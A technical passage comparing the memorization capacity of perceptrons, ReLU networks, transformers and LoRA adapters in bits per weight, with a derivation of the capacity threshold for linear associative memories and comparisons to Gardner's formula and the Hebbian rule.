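The capacities of two-layer networks and language models can be compared in bits. P coin-flip labels have 2^P equally likely combinations, so weights that reproduce all the labels must contain P bits. A network with a load of α patterns per weight therefore stores α bits of label information per weight.

Morris and colleagues trained language models on sequences of 64 random symbols from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each symbol carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. If the trained model gives the correct symbol a probability of one half, identifying that symbol takes only one more bit, and the model counts as having stored the other ten. The researchers added up the stored bits for data sets of different sizes and took the largest total as the model's capacity.

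| Network and task | Bits per weight |
|---|---|
| Perceptron, random labels, exact capacity | 2 |
| Treelike ReLU network, random labels, replica value | 2.65 |
| Fully connected ReLU network, random labels, one-step replica value | 3.8 |
| GPT-type models, random sequences (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 |
| Small transformers, random labels (Song and Ye) | 0.8 |

The measured capacity of a trained model depends on more than its number of weights. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-sequence experiment with LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen language model. The adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per weight, while a small model with all its weights trained stored 3.95, close to the earlier figure. Among adapters with about 37,000 weights, those in the feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per weight and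 those in the attention layers stored 2.03.

An adapter on a frozen model with random weights at first stored only 0.71 bits per weight, because the model's outputs were too small to make any symbol much more likely than the rest. Adding one trainable number to rescale the outputs raised this to 3.23 bits, slightly more than an adapter stored on a pretrained model.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) question whether memory grows in proportion to the number of weights in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* They trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form "subject, relation, object" and looked for the narrowest model that could recall them all. The required width grew only logarithmically with the number of facts. Each model had an embedding table, which holds one adjustable vector for each subject, object and relation. A model with 4,617 weights outside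 this table could recall all 49,920 facts it was trained on.

The facts contain about 700,000 bits, too many to store in those 4,617 weights, which hold fewer than 150,000 bits at 32 bits each. Most of the information must be in the embedding table, which grows with the number of subjects and contains 99% of the weights. When Basareh and colleagues count every weight, they find between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per weight in their six largest data sets, with signs of levelling off.

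Another of their experiments supports counting all the weights. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but varied the number of subjects and relations. With 9,216 subjects and one relation, a width of 6 was enough, while 96 subjects and 96 relations required a width of 45. Despite the difference in width, the two models stored similar amounts per weight, about 2.2 and 1.8 bits, when all the weights were counted.

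Basareh and colleagues found that facts with some structure, such as relations that hold in both directions, needed smaller models than random facts, but only after a thorough search for good training settings. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, both kinds of facts needed equally wide models.

The comparison with two-layer networks is therefore loose, especially because the measured values also depend on training length. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, the fully trained model rose from 3.04 to 3.95 bits per weight as training increased from 16,000 to 256,000 steps. Measurements in bits also count partial recall, while storage capacity requires every label to be right. Numerical precision has a smaller effect. When Morris and colleagues doubled the number of binary digits per weight, the average rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

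### A theory of factual recall

The linear associative memories mentioned in the section on fully connected networks are simple enough for an exact calculation. In the basic case, the memory is a single d × d matrix, and each of p inputs must score higher with its own target than with any other. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved that for random Gaussian vectors the largest possible p satisfies

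p ln p / d² = ½.

*Factual recall in linear associative memories* had derived the same value with the replica method, for a version in which each input has its own set of competing targets. Picking one of p targets takes log₂ p bits, so the capacity is ½/ln 2, or about 0.72, bits per weight.

Gardner's formula leads to the same threshold. If the matrix is scaled so that the scores of wrong targets have variance 1, the highest of p such scores is about √(2 ln p), and the correct score must exceed it. Each association is therefore like a pattern that a perceptron with d² weights must fit with a margin of at least κ = √(2 ln p). For large margins, Gardner's capacity is close to 1/κ², which gives p/d² = 1/(2 ln p).

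Barnfield and colleagues also study an easier task, in which the correct score only has to exceed the average of the top fraction r of competing scores. The number of associations per weight then stays finite as the memory grows. Their formula for the critical load is Gardner's α_c(κ), where κ is the average of the top fraction r of a standard Gaussian. When r is one tenth, κ is 1.75 and the memory holds about 0.25 associations per weight.

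The simplest way to build such a memory is the Hebbian rule, which sums the products of each target and its input. It reaches only a quarter of the capacity, p ln p / d² = ⅛. Its correct scores vary as much as the wrong ones, so their average has to be twice the required level to keep the lowest correct score above the highest wrong one. The optimal matrix keeps nearly all correct scores just above the required level.

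Splitting the matrix into two linear layers with a narrower hidden layer between them reduces the capacity by a smaller proportion than the number of weights. With a hidden layer a quarter as wide as the input, the network has half as many weights as the full matrix, but the threshold falls only from 0.50 to 0.31, so it stores about 62% as many associations. Trained networks behave the same way when associations share competitors, a case that the proof of the upper limit doesn't cover.

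The theory's 0.72 bits per weight is well below the roughly 2 bits that Basareh and colleagues measured. One likely reason is that the theory assumes fixed, random input and target vectors, while training a transformer also adjusts its embeddings, which contained almost all the weights in their largest models.
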